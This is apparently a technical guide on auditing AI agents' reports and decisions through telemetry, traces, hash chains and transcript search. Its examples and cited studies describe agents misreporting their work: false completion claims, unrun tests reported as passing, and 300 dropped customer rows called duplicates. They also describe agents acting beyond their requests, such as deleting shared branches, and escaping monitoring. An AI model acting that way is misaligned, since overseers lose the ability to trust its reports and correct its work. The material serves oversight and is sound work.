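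| Load the merged file into the live customer database | Yes, with a backup | Everyone who uses the database | Uncertain, with 300 customers missing | Wait |
| Leave 300 rows out of a new file that nobody uses yet | Yes, from the originals | Only the new file | Uncertain | Proceed, and put the choice first in the record |
| Choose the order of the columns | Yes | Only the new file | Probably | Proceed; no record needed |

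The third row changes category once the company sends invoices from the merged file, because the missing customers then affect people outside the task and restoring them no longer repairs everything. The manager therefore has to settle the question before anyone uses the file.

Two past incidents in Anthropic's log show why the rule requires an exact action and target. In both, the agent had a request that resembled permission. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. Another wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

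Automated checks also have trouble making this distinction. An early version of Anthropic's check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

An agent inside running software can't stop to ask a person every time a policy leaves a decision open. For the refund on day 34, the shop could decide in advance which circumstances justify an exception and up to what amount. The agent would then grant those refunds itself, record which circumstance justified each one, and pass other requests to an employee before paying anything.

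## Checking the agent's report against its work

Even without a decision record, a reviewer can check each claim in the agent's report against the diff, the transcript and the data. The reviewer also has to look through the work for decisions missing from the report, because a report can leave out a decision even if every sentence in it is accurate.

### From report to verdicts

1. **Split the report into checkable claims.** One sentence may contain several. Set aside opinions, such as a remark that the code is now cleaner.
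2. **Work out what each claim covers.** Note its object (which file, page or service), its scope (all cases or some), its conditions (which inputs and settings) and its version (which state of the code or data).
3. **Find the record that could support it.** For an action, look for the tool call that performed it and the result that came back. For an outcome, look for a check of that outcome on the same object and version, under the same conditions.
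4. **Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.** If the relevant record is missing, the claim is normally unresolved.
5. **List the material changes that the report omits.** Start from the diff and the transcript, and ask whether the report covers each change.

Claims about outcomes need the most care at step 3. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' claims with the logs of their tool calls. In one case, an agent reported "All tests pass" but had only read files and searched the test files for text. The log contradicts the implication that the agent ran the tests, but it does not show whether they would have passed.

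The report on the customer files reads "removed 1,500 duplicates; all tests pass", which contains three claims.

| Claim | What it covers | Record to check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script removed 1,500 rows | Both input files | The log's totals of 10,000 rows read and 8,500 written | Supported |
| It removed all 1,500 as duplicates | Every removed row | The script, and a count of rows without an email address in the original files | Contradicted: it matched 1,200 and dropped 300 unmatched |
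| All tests pass | Five test rows, all with emails and readable dates | The test output, if it comes after the last edit to the script | Supported for those five rows |

The second verdict is about what the script did. Someone would still have to compare names and telephone numbers to find out whether any of the 300 were duplicates.

Step 5 adds three choices that are missing from the report: matching on email, keeping the latest row and filling in today's date. The loss of the 300 customers is also missing, and a false claim hides it.

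The two problems can also occur separately. If the agent had written "removed 1,200 duplicates", the claim would be true and would pass steps 1 to 4. The only problem would be that the report didn't mention the missing customers. A reviewer could still find them, but only by asking what else the script did, since 10,000 minus 1,200 is 8,800 and the file has 8,500 rows.

### What agents misreport

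Yang and colleagues studied false and unsupported claims in SWE-chat, the public collection of agent sessions. They call a claim unfaithful if it contradicts the records or goes beyond what the records establish.

To find clear examples, they started from the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as misreporting and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the error or corrected it. This gave 395 claims, 339 of which had good enough records to classify. Two of the researchers independently sorted these into eleven subtypes, which form four categories. Some claims have more than one label, so the counts add up to more than 339.

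| Category (share of claims) | Subtype | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | Wrong quantity | 11 |
| | Wrong account of an action | 13 |
| | Wrong result of a check | 21 |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | Wrong source of information | 3 |
| | Wrong object | 13 |
| | Wrong version | 12 |
| Overstated task success (69.3%) | Work less complete than claimed | 110 |
| | Promised behaviour fails under some condition | 71 |
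| | Partial result presented as proof that something works | 56 |
| Faulty technical explanations (12.4%) | Unsupported cause | 25 |
| | Incorrect technical rule | 17 |

The "1,500 duplicates" would probably count as a wrong quantity. Errors in the larger groups are harder to catch because the agent has often done real work and passed tests. In one session, a user wanted changes added to an existing pull request. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the project's main repository, and the pull request was linked to the contributor's own copy, so the changes were never added to the pull request.

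Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had run on an older version, and the new one had not started. In another case, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. Recording at step 2 what was checked, which version it was and under what conditions it ran would expose the gap between the check and the claim in each of these reports.

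These examples come only from errors that a user noticed, so they can't show how common unfaithful claims are. To measure that, Yang and colleagues drew 500 other sessions at random and took at most one report from each. Excluding those outside the study's scope or of unclear status left 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained more than one.

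The figure may be too low, because the annotators could not settle some claims and may have missed others. It also counts reports whose unfaithful claims conceal nothing serious. For example, one agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder held 10, but all the new items it had created were there. Yang and colleagues advise taking the most care when checking claims that determine what people accept, merge, deploy or build on.

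Checking early also saves effort. When a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time.

### Auditing claims of completion

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared reports with records in a more controlled setting. In their benchmark, coding agents create, extend or improve other agents. For the creation and improvement tasks, they checked each final report against the agent's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it received. They counted a report as unsupported only if those records contradicted it, so a later failure on hidden tests was not enough by itself.

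| | Creation tasks | Improvement tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 |
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Of those, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 |
| Reports that admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Of those, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 |

The records contradicted 9 of the 40 claims of completion and none of the 21 admissions. Reports that claim completion are therefore the better ones to check first, although 21 admissions are too few to show that admissions are always reliable.

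Several of the errors were mismatches between the agent's report and the delivered version of its program. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but it had never run the version that was delivered. GPT-5.5 described features of a later revision, but the benchmark had selected an earlier one for delivery because that one scored higher.

In the tasks that extended existing products, 33 runs delivered a product, and in 13 of them the agent inside the delivered product reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. One agent reported that a workspace change had been applied exactly once, when the local copy had received no change. AI tools proposed the labels for this analysis, and the researchers reviewed them.

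The same steps work for the shop's refund agent. If the agent writes in the customer's file that it gave the day-34 refund because the product was faulty, the reviewer can compare that claim with the customer's message, which mentions only a hospital stay.

### How FaithDetector checks claims

Checking every claim by hand takes time, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, based on GPT-6 Astra, to automate the first four steps. It receives the complete report and the related record of the session up to the report, but not the user's later objections or the agent's admissions, which would give away the answer.

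FaithDetector picks out the checkable claims in the report, compares them with the record and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with a quotation, the evidence and a reason. It uses the categories from the first study to decide what to look for. The baseline used the same model and inputs, but its prompt was only "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

The comparison covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the annotated reports. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so both groups count equally, whatever their size.

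| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |

The largest gain is in recall. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the difference and the baseline did not. FaithDetector can also be too strict. In another case, an agent claimed that an installation command had created a file, which the command normally does, but FaithDetector rejected the claim because the agent never checked that the file was there.

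The researchers used their own labels as the correct answers and acknowledge that these labels may share errors with the detector. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the categories, because the two methods differed in other ways, such as answer format.

A less capable model can accept far too many claims when used as a checker. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge claims that simple matching rules could not settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the human coder accepted 36%. The two agreed on only 56%, and the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. A team that wants to automate this step should first compare the model's verdicts with a human's on its own reports.

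### When unfaithful claims are rare

A detector's precision depends on how common unfaithful claims are among those it checks. If *p* is the share of claims that are unfaithful, *r* the detector's recall and *f* the share of faithful claims it wrongly flags, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

FaithDetector passed 97.76% of faithful claims, so its false-alarm rate *f* is 2.24%. Together with its precision and recall, this implies that about 484 of the 2,356 tested claims, or 20.5%, were unfaithful. It flagged about 421 of these, missed about 63, and wrongly flagged about 42 faithful claims.

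Now suppose that only 2% of claims were unfaithful, because agents had become more accurate or because a team checked a type of claim that is seldom wrong. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, checking 10,000 claims would give the following results.

| | 20.5% unfaithful | 2% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims | 2,054 | 200 |
| Caught | 1,787 | 174 |
| False alarms | 178 | 220 |
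| Precision | 91% | 44% |

If 2% of claims were unfaithful, more than half of the alarms would be false. People who keep finding nothing wrong may stop reading alarms carefully, as many do with permission prompts. The detector would still be useful, since it would narrow 10,000 claims to 394 and miss only 26 of the 200 unfaithful ones, but each alarm would only be a reason to look at the evidence. The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, which may not hold for different agents or projects.

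Estimates of how common the problem is vary widely with the method. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. Its simple score, based on the description's length, the file types it mentions and the kind of task, missed 45% of the misaligned descriptions in a hand-checked sample. The score also can't test claims about what happened during the session. A team should measure the rate in its own reports instead of relying on a published estimate.

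### Finding what the report leaves out

FaithDetector checks only the claims a report makes, and its scores do not measure how well it finds omitted decisions. It could correctly label the claim "removed 1,200 duplicates" faithful even if the report left out that 300 customers were missing. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would favour reports that leave things out.

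Omissions also occur in practice. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had left consequential changes out of their reports, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. Gong and colleagues classified 432 pull-request descriptions that partly or wholly failed to match the code. In 45.4% of them, the main problem was a claimed change that the code did not contain, and in 22.0% it was the omission of significant changes. They found many of these descriptions using a score that gives the most weight to whether files of the types mentioned had changed, so it is probably better at finding false claims than omissions.

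Counting unmentioned actions is a poor way to find important omissions. In 5,115 SWE-chat sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions on average. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so most of these omissions are unavoidable. Readers also don't need to know about every file the agent opened.

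In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of information more directly. They generated 4,799 questions about what had happened in 37 bug-fixing tasks, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. A model answered the questions once from the agent's reports and once from the full record, scoring 52.0% with the reports and 92.7% with the record. On 125 questions that models had judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions in two other checks, it scored 55.3% with the reports and 91.4% with the record.

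The gap was still 34.8 percentage points in 30 tasks where the final code passed hidden tests, even though the agent had just been told to assess the remaining risk. In one session on Django, the agent discovered that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices under certain custom settings, but its reports never explained when this would happen.

Two people examined 195 facts that the model could not recover from the reports. They estimated that 55% to 59% of the loss came from facts that a report mentioned without enough detail, and 34% to 42% from facts it did not mention. In a further test, adding a bare mention of a fact did not measurably help readers answer questions about it, but adding evidence did.

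Step 5 should therefore count a change as disclosed only if the responsible person could learn from the report what changed and how far the effect reaches. "Cleaned up incomplete rows" would mention rule (c), but the manager could not tell from it that 300 customers were gone.

A report can be more informative without being longer. When Xu and colleagues gave a model the full record and had it rewrite reports at about the same length, the share of questions that readers could answer rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. The customer report could read: "Removed 1,200 rows with a repeated email address. Left out 300 rows with no email address, without checking whether they were duplicates." The agent can also supply missing details on request, if someone knows what to ask. In the same study, agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly during the session.

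An efficient way to begin step 5 is to list the planned steps that the agent dropped or replaced, then look for each one in the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had planned. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. They compared only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so this does not prove that the reports were false.

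## Recording enough to reconstruct a decision

A reviewer can check an agent's report only against records that exist. For the refund on day 34, the shop has only the log line "refund issued, success". To explain the refund, the shop would need fuller records that its software made at the time.

### Events and grounds

An event log records what happened, when, and which person or program did it. To reconstruct a decision, a reviewer also needs the rules and information the agent had, the options open to it, and the answer it gave. TechTarget makes a similar distinction between an audit trail and a decision trail. In its hiring example, an audit trail can show that a manager approved a candidate, but a decision trail also has to show what the manager saw, which may have been a summary that left out part of the interview.

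A full record of a model's inputs and outputs doesn't show what happened inside the model, but a reviewer can use it to rule out some explanations. For example, if a shop's agent paid a customer and the customer's saved message contains no threat of a bad review, such a threat wasn't the reason the agent paid.

The following fields are a reasonable minimum for both kinds of agent.

| Field | What to keep | What it can settle |
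|---|---|---|
| Instruction and rules | The text the model received, and the version of each policy or rules file | Whether the policy allowed exceptions that day |
| Model and settings | The exact model version, effort level and sampling settings | Whether the supplier had just changed the model |
| Context supplied | Documents, earlier messages, and any summary that replaced them | Whether the agent knew about the hospital stay |
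| Tools available | The tools the agent could have called, with their limits | Whether it could have passed the request to an employee |
| Calls and results | Each call's arguments and output, in order | Which delivery date the agent received |
| Delegated tasks | The text sent to another agent, and its reply | Which agent decided to drop the 300 rows |
| Approvals | The person or rule that approved, and the exact action | Whether anyone agreed to delete the original files |
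| State before and after | Versions or fingerprints of files and records, with counts | How many customers went missing |
| Product | The commit or transaction that resulted | Which code or payment the record explains |

The list of available tools is easy to leave out of the record because the agent may not have used most of them. But if the refund agent had no tool for referring a request to an employee, it could only pay or refuse, so the shop's developers had already made part of the decision.

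### A trace of the refund

A trace arranges these fields by operation. Each span in it covers one operation and has a start time, a duration, a set of named values called attributes, and a link to the span that started it. Here is a constructed trace for the day-34 refund, with most of the timing left out:

```
refund request, order 5512
├─ agent run            policy v12, prompt v31, model version,
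│  │                    tools: get_order, refer_to_employee
│  ├─ model call        input: policy, customer's message
│  ├─ tool: get_order   result: delivered 34 days ago, $38
│  └─ model call        answer: refund
│                       clause: "Exceptions are possible..."
│                       fact: customer was in hospital
├─ approval             rule: automatic below $50
└─ payment              order 5512: paid -> refunded
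```

The order system returned the correct number of days, and the agent relied on the exceptions clause, so a miscount is unlikely. The fault the agent cited appears in the customer's message, so the agent did not invent it. The trace also shows that no employee looked at the request, because a rule approved the payment.

The trace includes the clause and the fact only because the developers required the agent to return them with its answer. Both are text from the model. A reviewer can check that the clause exists and that the customer mentioned a hospital, but can't tell whether the agent would have paid without that detail.

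The merge script needs much less than a trace. A few counters in its ordinary log would have exposed the missing customers:

`read=10000 written=8500 duplicates=1200 no_email=300 dates_replaced=45`

The figure of 45 is invented, like the rest of the example. The first four counters have to balance, because every row that the script reads must end up in the new file or in a category of removed rows:

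10,000 = 8,500 + 1,200 + 300

This check also works when no line of code explicitly drops the rows. If a library's grouping function had left them out by default, the script would have had no `no_email` counter, and the remaining figures would have fallen 300 short. The dates need a separate counter because replacing a date doesn't change the number of rows.

The manager could ask for all this in the original request: "Count the rows you remove or alter, by reason, and stop if the totals don't balance." An agent can still put a row in the wrong category, as happened in the work report, so someone should compare at least one category with the original files.

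### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides a common format for traces, metrics and logs. Its semantic conventions standardise the names of spans and attributes, so that one company's tools can read records produced by another's. The conventions for generative AI cover calls to models. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, lists operations for creating an agent, invoking it, planning and executing a tool.

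These conventions are unfinished. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and its page on agent and framework spans both had the status "Development". In a May overview, the database company Greptime (2026) found no public timeline for a stable version and expected that names might still change. The conventions have since moved to their own repository, and in August TrueFoundry still gave their status as Development.

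OpenTelemetry asks tools built on older versions of its conventions to keep the older names by default and offer the newest ones as an option. Two tools can therefore use different names for the same operation, and a search written for one may miss entries from the other. A team that stores traces should store the version of the conventions with them.

Recording content is also optional. TrueFoundry notes that the event containing a model call's details is opt-in and that support for it varies between programming languages. Without content, the refund trace would still show two model calls, a tool call and their durations, but not the policy text, the customer's message or the agent's answer, which provided most of the explanation for the refund.

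### What Claude Code and Codex export

Besides saving a local transcript, Claude Code can send telemetry to a server that the organisation chooses. Anthropic's *Monitoring* reference describes this export as opt-in. Traces need a further setting and are still in beta. Even with both turned on, most of the content is missing until someone enables it separately.

| Content | Without further settings | Setting that adds it | Limit once enabled |
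|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Length only | `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | None given |
| Agent's messages | Length only | `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES`, or the prompt setting if this one is unset | 60 KB each |
| Commands and tool arguments | Left out | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Commands in full; other arguments cut at 512 characters |
| Full input and output of tools | Left out | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT`, with traces on | 60 KB each |
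| Complete requests to the model and its responses | Left out | `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | 60 KB each, or no limit if saved as files |
| Reasoning text | Redacted | None | Always redacted |

The 512-character limit can hide judgement calls made in code. If an agent writes the merge script to a file, the script is an argument of the tool call, so the event will probably cut it off before all four rules appear. The team needs the transcript, the full tool content or the commit to read the rest.

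Claude Code records each decision to accept or reject a tool call, along with the decision's source. The value `user_temporary` means a person chose "Yes" at a prompt. The value `config` covers project settings, company policy, tools that count as safe, and permission the user gave earlier in the session. The event doesn't indicate which applied, so a long run of accepted calls marked `config` is no evidence that anyone looked at them.

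Codex follows the same pattern but records less detail. According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, the export is off by default, and Codex redacts prompts unless the user chooses to include them. It records the start of a conversation (with the model, reasoning settings and approval policy), requests to the model, and tool calls. For each tool call, it records whether the approval came from the settings or the user, but only a snippet of the tool's output. If the count of missing email addresses came late in a long output, the snippet might not include it.

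### From a line of code to a session

A reviewer who finds a puzzling line usually wants to see the session that produced it. With tool details enabled, Claude Code's telemetry includes the identifier of each commit that the agent makes successfully. That gives the reviewer a path from the code to the conversation:

1. Use `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit behind the filter on email addresses.
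2. Search the telemetry for that commit's identifier and note the session.
3. Open the session's transcript and go to the tool call that wrote the line.

Messages and tool calls have identifiers that appear in both the telemetry and the transcript, so the two records can be linked. But Anthropic warns that the transcript's format is internal and that any release may break these links.

Session-capture tools keep the conversation closer to the code. SpecStory, the source of most of the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, exports chat histories as files. Entire, a newer tool, saves the agent's session with the commit it led to. Agent Trace, an open format proposed by the makers of the Cursor editor, is more precise because an entry can link a range of lines in a file to the conversation and the model that produced them.

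GitLab's governance dashboard, now in beta, collects sessions from GitLab's own agents, Claude Code, Cursor and Codex in one place, and records the model, tools and project for each session. For sessions on GitLab's own agent platform, a reviewer can also read the developer's prompt and download a copy that nobody can alter. A background job collects Cursor and Codex sessions every 30 minutes, so the latest part of a session may exist only on the developer's machine.

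Ordinary development can break all these links. If someone reformats a file, `git blame` shows the reformatting commit. If a team squashes several commits into one before merging, the new commit has an identifier that the agent's telemetry won't contain. An omission leaves no line to run `git blame` on. If an agent left a filter out of a migrated form, for example, the reviewer has to start from the feature and find the sessions in which an agent worked on it.

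### Gaps in the telemetry

All the telemetry described so far comes from the harness. *Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026) compared Claude Code's telemetry on Windows with two other sources: the network traffic between the harness and the model, and the operating system's list of programs that started.

In an ordinary run, all three sources showed that the command had run, but the telemetry contained the command as the model had written it, not the longer script in which the harness had wrapped it. That script also wrote a file of its own. When a command used a variable for the computer's name, the telemetry kept the variable, while the operating system's record contained the actual name. If the merge script's input were `$CUSTOMER_DIR`, the telemetry would not show which folder the agent had read, but fingerprints of the input files would.

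The operating system also recorded 26 programs that the harness had started without a request from the model, including many `git` commands. None appeared in the telemetry or the network traffic. They were probably harmless, but they show that a list of tool calls doesn't include everything that ran. In another test, an outside tool did nothing but reported success, and the telemetry recorded a success. Holmwood concludes that teams need the operating system's records as well. However, one tool call produced about 900 entries in those records, and none included the user's prompt.

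Programs that the agent starts can also be missing from the record. Claude Code doesn't pass them its export settings, so a merge script with its own counters and spans won't send that data to the team's server unless someone adds the settings to the command. When tracing is on, Claude Code does pass on an identifier that lets the script attach its spans to the agent's trace. Agents that Claude Code starts are easier to follow, because their spans nest under the tool call that launched them and the whole chain appears as one trace.

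In a long session, Claude Code may replace the conversation with a summary. Its telemetry records the event and the approximate size of the context before and after. A reviewer can see that the context shrank from, say, 150,000 tokens to 20,000, but would need the complete requests to the model to check whether the instruction "Keep every customer" was still there.

Claude Code never exports reasoning text, and Codex has only a readable summary of it, so a reviewer has to rely on the agent's messages and actions and interpret them carefully.

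### Codex's encrypted delegation

Agents increasingly pass parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* that Codex has encrypted the instructions a main agent gives its subagents since early June 2026. The session history contains an unreadable string where the task description used to be.

Suppose the agent in the merge example had asked a subagent to clean up the rows. A reviewer could still find the filter on email addresses in the diff, but couldn't tell whether the main agent had asked for it or the subagent had added it on its own. The owner would still have the same choice to make about the 300 customers, but the team wouldn't know which agent's instructions to change.

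OpenAI has given no reason for the encryption. The Decoder considers it plausible that OpenAI wants to stop competitors from training models on these instructions, or to pass them between requests without keeping readable text on its servers.

On 13 June, Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, requested a change on GitHub that would serve both purposes. Codex would still send the encrypted message to the subagent but would also write a readable copy to the local history and the telemetry, as Vaughan describes in *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026). Remizov's trial version lets the user choose between encryption alone, encryption with a copy, and plain text. It limits each message to 8 KiB so that the records don't grow without bound. The request was still open in mid-July, according to Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026).

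OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at first encrypted the instructions even when developers switched the feature off, but later went back to readable ones. In July, encryption was compulsory for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, while Luna, the smallest version, still used readable instructions. Because the behaviour depends on the model and the release, a team should test its own installation by having the agent delegate a harmless task and checking whether the task's text appears in the saved session.

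### Hash chains and outside witnesses

A complete record is of little use in a dispute if someone could have edited it. The agent should not have write access to the stored records, and ideally neither should the people whose work they cover. A hash chain also helps detect later changes.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source package by Brian Kuan that works this way. It runs inside an agent and writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Each line also contains a hash of the line before it, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. In symbols,

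hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where rᵢ is the i-th record, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous line, and H is the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone changes record 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in line 41. Anyone with the file can run this check without a key or the vendor's permission.

The check fails if the person who made the change also controls the whole file. That person can delete record 40, recompute every later hash and produce a consistent chain. To expose this, an outside witness has to note the number of records and the latest hash at regular intervals. If the witness noted 500 records on Monday and the same stretch of the file has 499 on Tuesday, somebody removed one. Kuan plans to fund the project with a paid witness service, so he has an interest in recommending one, but any party that the operator doesn't control can be the witness.

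A witness can't detect an event that the software never recorded, or one that someone removed before the witness's first check. To catch these, the shop needs a second source that counts the same events. If the payment company lists 212 refunds for the month and the shop has 211 decision records, one refund has no record explaining it. The row balance in the merge script works the same way.

### Privacy, cost and retention

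The fields that explain a decision are often the most sensitive. The refund trace records a customer's hospital stay, which is health information, and the merge session may contain thousands of email addresses. Tool output can also include passwords and access keys. Anthropic advises organisations to filter or redact such values on the server that receives the telemetry.

Halo-record stores a hash and a redacted summary of the arguments, never the raw arguments. A reviewer can use the hash to confirm that a given message is the one the agent received, but only if someone kept the message. Hashing also protects some values poorly. Anyone who suspects that a particular email address is in the records can hash it and look for a match, unless the software mixes in a secret value before hashing.

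Storage depends heavily on the settings. Each request to a model repeats the conversation so far, so saving complete requests means saving the early messages again and again. If every turn adds *s* kilobytes and the session has *n* turns, the requests add up to

*s* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

At 5 KB per turn, storing every complete request takes about 9 MB for a 60-turn session and about 900 MB for a 600-turn session, if nothing shortens the context. A transcript of the longer session, with each message stored once, would take about 3 MB. It is therefore best to store complete requests only for agents whose decisions affect money, access or data that nobody could restore.

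A company may not notice missing customers until it sends its yearly invoices, but Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. As a compromise, the team can keep versions, counts, approvals and commit identifiers for years, and the full text for a shorter period under restricted access. If an owner questions a decision before its full text is deleted, the team can save the full record.

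### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by its provider and users. Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases.

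These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. An ordinary coding agent or a shop's refund agent would usually fall outside both groups.

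Article 12 is also about events. It prescribes a short list of fields only for remote biometric identification, so a company that screens job applicants has to work out which grounds its logs need to contain. A log that lists every rejected applicant with a time and a score may partly meet the legal requirement, but a reviewer can't tell from it which unstated rule the agent applied to reject them.

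## Searching transcripts for decisions

A complete transcript is useful only if reviewers can find the decisions in it. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* notes that a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Few reviewers will read that much for every task, so they need a way to narrow it to a short list of possible decisions.

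### From transcript to candidates

1. **Line up the transcript with the instruction and the diff.** Note which tool call wrote each part of the diff. Add any calls that changed something outside it, such as a database.
2. **Mark six kinds of passage**, listed in the table below.
3. **Join evidence from distant steps.** For each mark, look back for what the agent had seen by then, and forward for what it did and reported.
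4. **Write one entry per choice**, with the step numbers, a quotation, the alternative and whether the report disclosed the choice. Leave out ideas that the agent raised but never acted on.
5. **Have a person confirm a sample**, including some sessions in which the search found nothing.

| Passage to mark | How it might look in a merge session |
|---|---|
| Alternative considered | "Could match these on name and phone" |
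| Requirement reinterpreted | "'Customer' presumably means someone with an email address" |
| Approach abandoned | The agent writes a function and deletes it ten steps later |
| Fallback after an error | An error message, then an edit that adds a default value |
| Test changed | A failed test, then an edit to the expected result |
| Action outside the named files or systems | A command that deletes a file the instruction never mentions |

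The wording to look for differs between models. When Wang and Zhang had agents report requirements they were handling differently, GPT-5.6 Luna most often said it had reinterpreted the requirement (36 of 90 items), while DeepSeek V4 Flash most often assumed that some cases would not arise (95 of 227). The agents wrote these reports on request, so their unprompted reasoning may use other phrases, but a search tuned to one model could easily miss the wording another uses.

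### A merge session, step by step

The following steps come from a constructed transcript of the customer-file merge.

| Step | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Counted the empty values in each column | 300 of 10,000 rows have no email address |
| 10 | Wrote that it could match those rows on name and telephone number, but that the spelling of names varies | None |
| 17 | Ran a first script that removed repeated email addresses | 8,501 rows left |
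| 18 | Wrote that the script had treated all the empty addresses as one customer, and that filtering them out first would be simplest | None |
| 19 | Added the filter and a sort by date | Error: cannot read the date "spring 2019" |
| 20 | Added an error handler that fills in today's date | 8,500 rows written |
| 31 | Ran the tests on five rows | All pass |
| 32 | Reported "removed 1,500 duplicates; all tests pass" | None |

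The problem is visible only when steps 9, 10, 18, 19 and 32 are read together. They show that the agent had the figure of 300, named a way to keep the rows, dropped them and then reported them as duplicates. Viewed separately, step 9 is a routine count, the filter in step 19 looks like ordinary cleaning, and the total in step 32 agrees with the log. If the manager had written "Keep every customer", step 10 would be enough to classify the choice as a relaxed requirement.

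Steps 19 and 20 contain a second candidate, the substituted date. The agent never commented on the other two rules, converting addresses to lower case and keeping the latest row, so the reviewer has to find those choices in the diff.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which detection also depends on connecting steps in the transcript. An agent running GPT-5.4 had to run three scripts from a research project and report the labels in the final plot. In messages 16 and 17, it opened the plotting script, which contained the labels. Message 26 restated the instruction to run the scripts, then raised the possibility of running only minimal steps. The agent never ran the scripts. A second model, checking transcripts for leaked answers, connected the opened file with the missing runs.

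### Text search, fixed rules and model readers

A text search looks for words. A fixed rule uses the transcript's structure, for example by listing every file edit that directly follows an error. A model reader is a language model that receives a transcript and a question about it.

| Method | What it could find in the merge session | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "simplest" or "could match" | Steps 10 and 18 | The agent may use other words |
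| Rule: an edit directly after an error | Step 20, every time | It finds only events with a recognisable structure |
| Model reader: "Which choices did the instruction leave open?" | All the linked steps, with an explanation | It can miss choices or invent them |

In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find sessions in which an agent had refused a cybersecurity task. The search found a few cases, but agents refused in many different ways, and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious words. A model that read the transcripts then detected refusals with an F1 of 0.998 on 400 test samples. One researcher labelled the samples, which the team considered acceptable because refusals are fairly objective. The score is unlikely to carry over to judgement calls, which are much harder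 to recognise.

The methods work best together. *Transect* (2026) uses fixed scanners to extract token counts, tool activity and human approvals without calling a model. It uses model readers to classify behaviour, but warns that their labels can be wrong. In the merge session, fixed rules could list every changed test, every edit after an error and every write outside the project folder. A model reader could then look for the reason for each.

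Transluce's tool Docent also separates query steps from reading steps. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the user describes a question to a coding agent, which writes a script containing both. Query steps filter and count records, and give the same answer each time. Reading steps send text to a language model. In one example, the script selects 100 transcripts, has a model summarise the mistakes in each, and has another model sort the summaries into 5 to 10 groups. Because an agent writes the script, the script's filters may also contain judgement calls. The user can see each step and require approval before a reading step runs.

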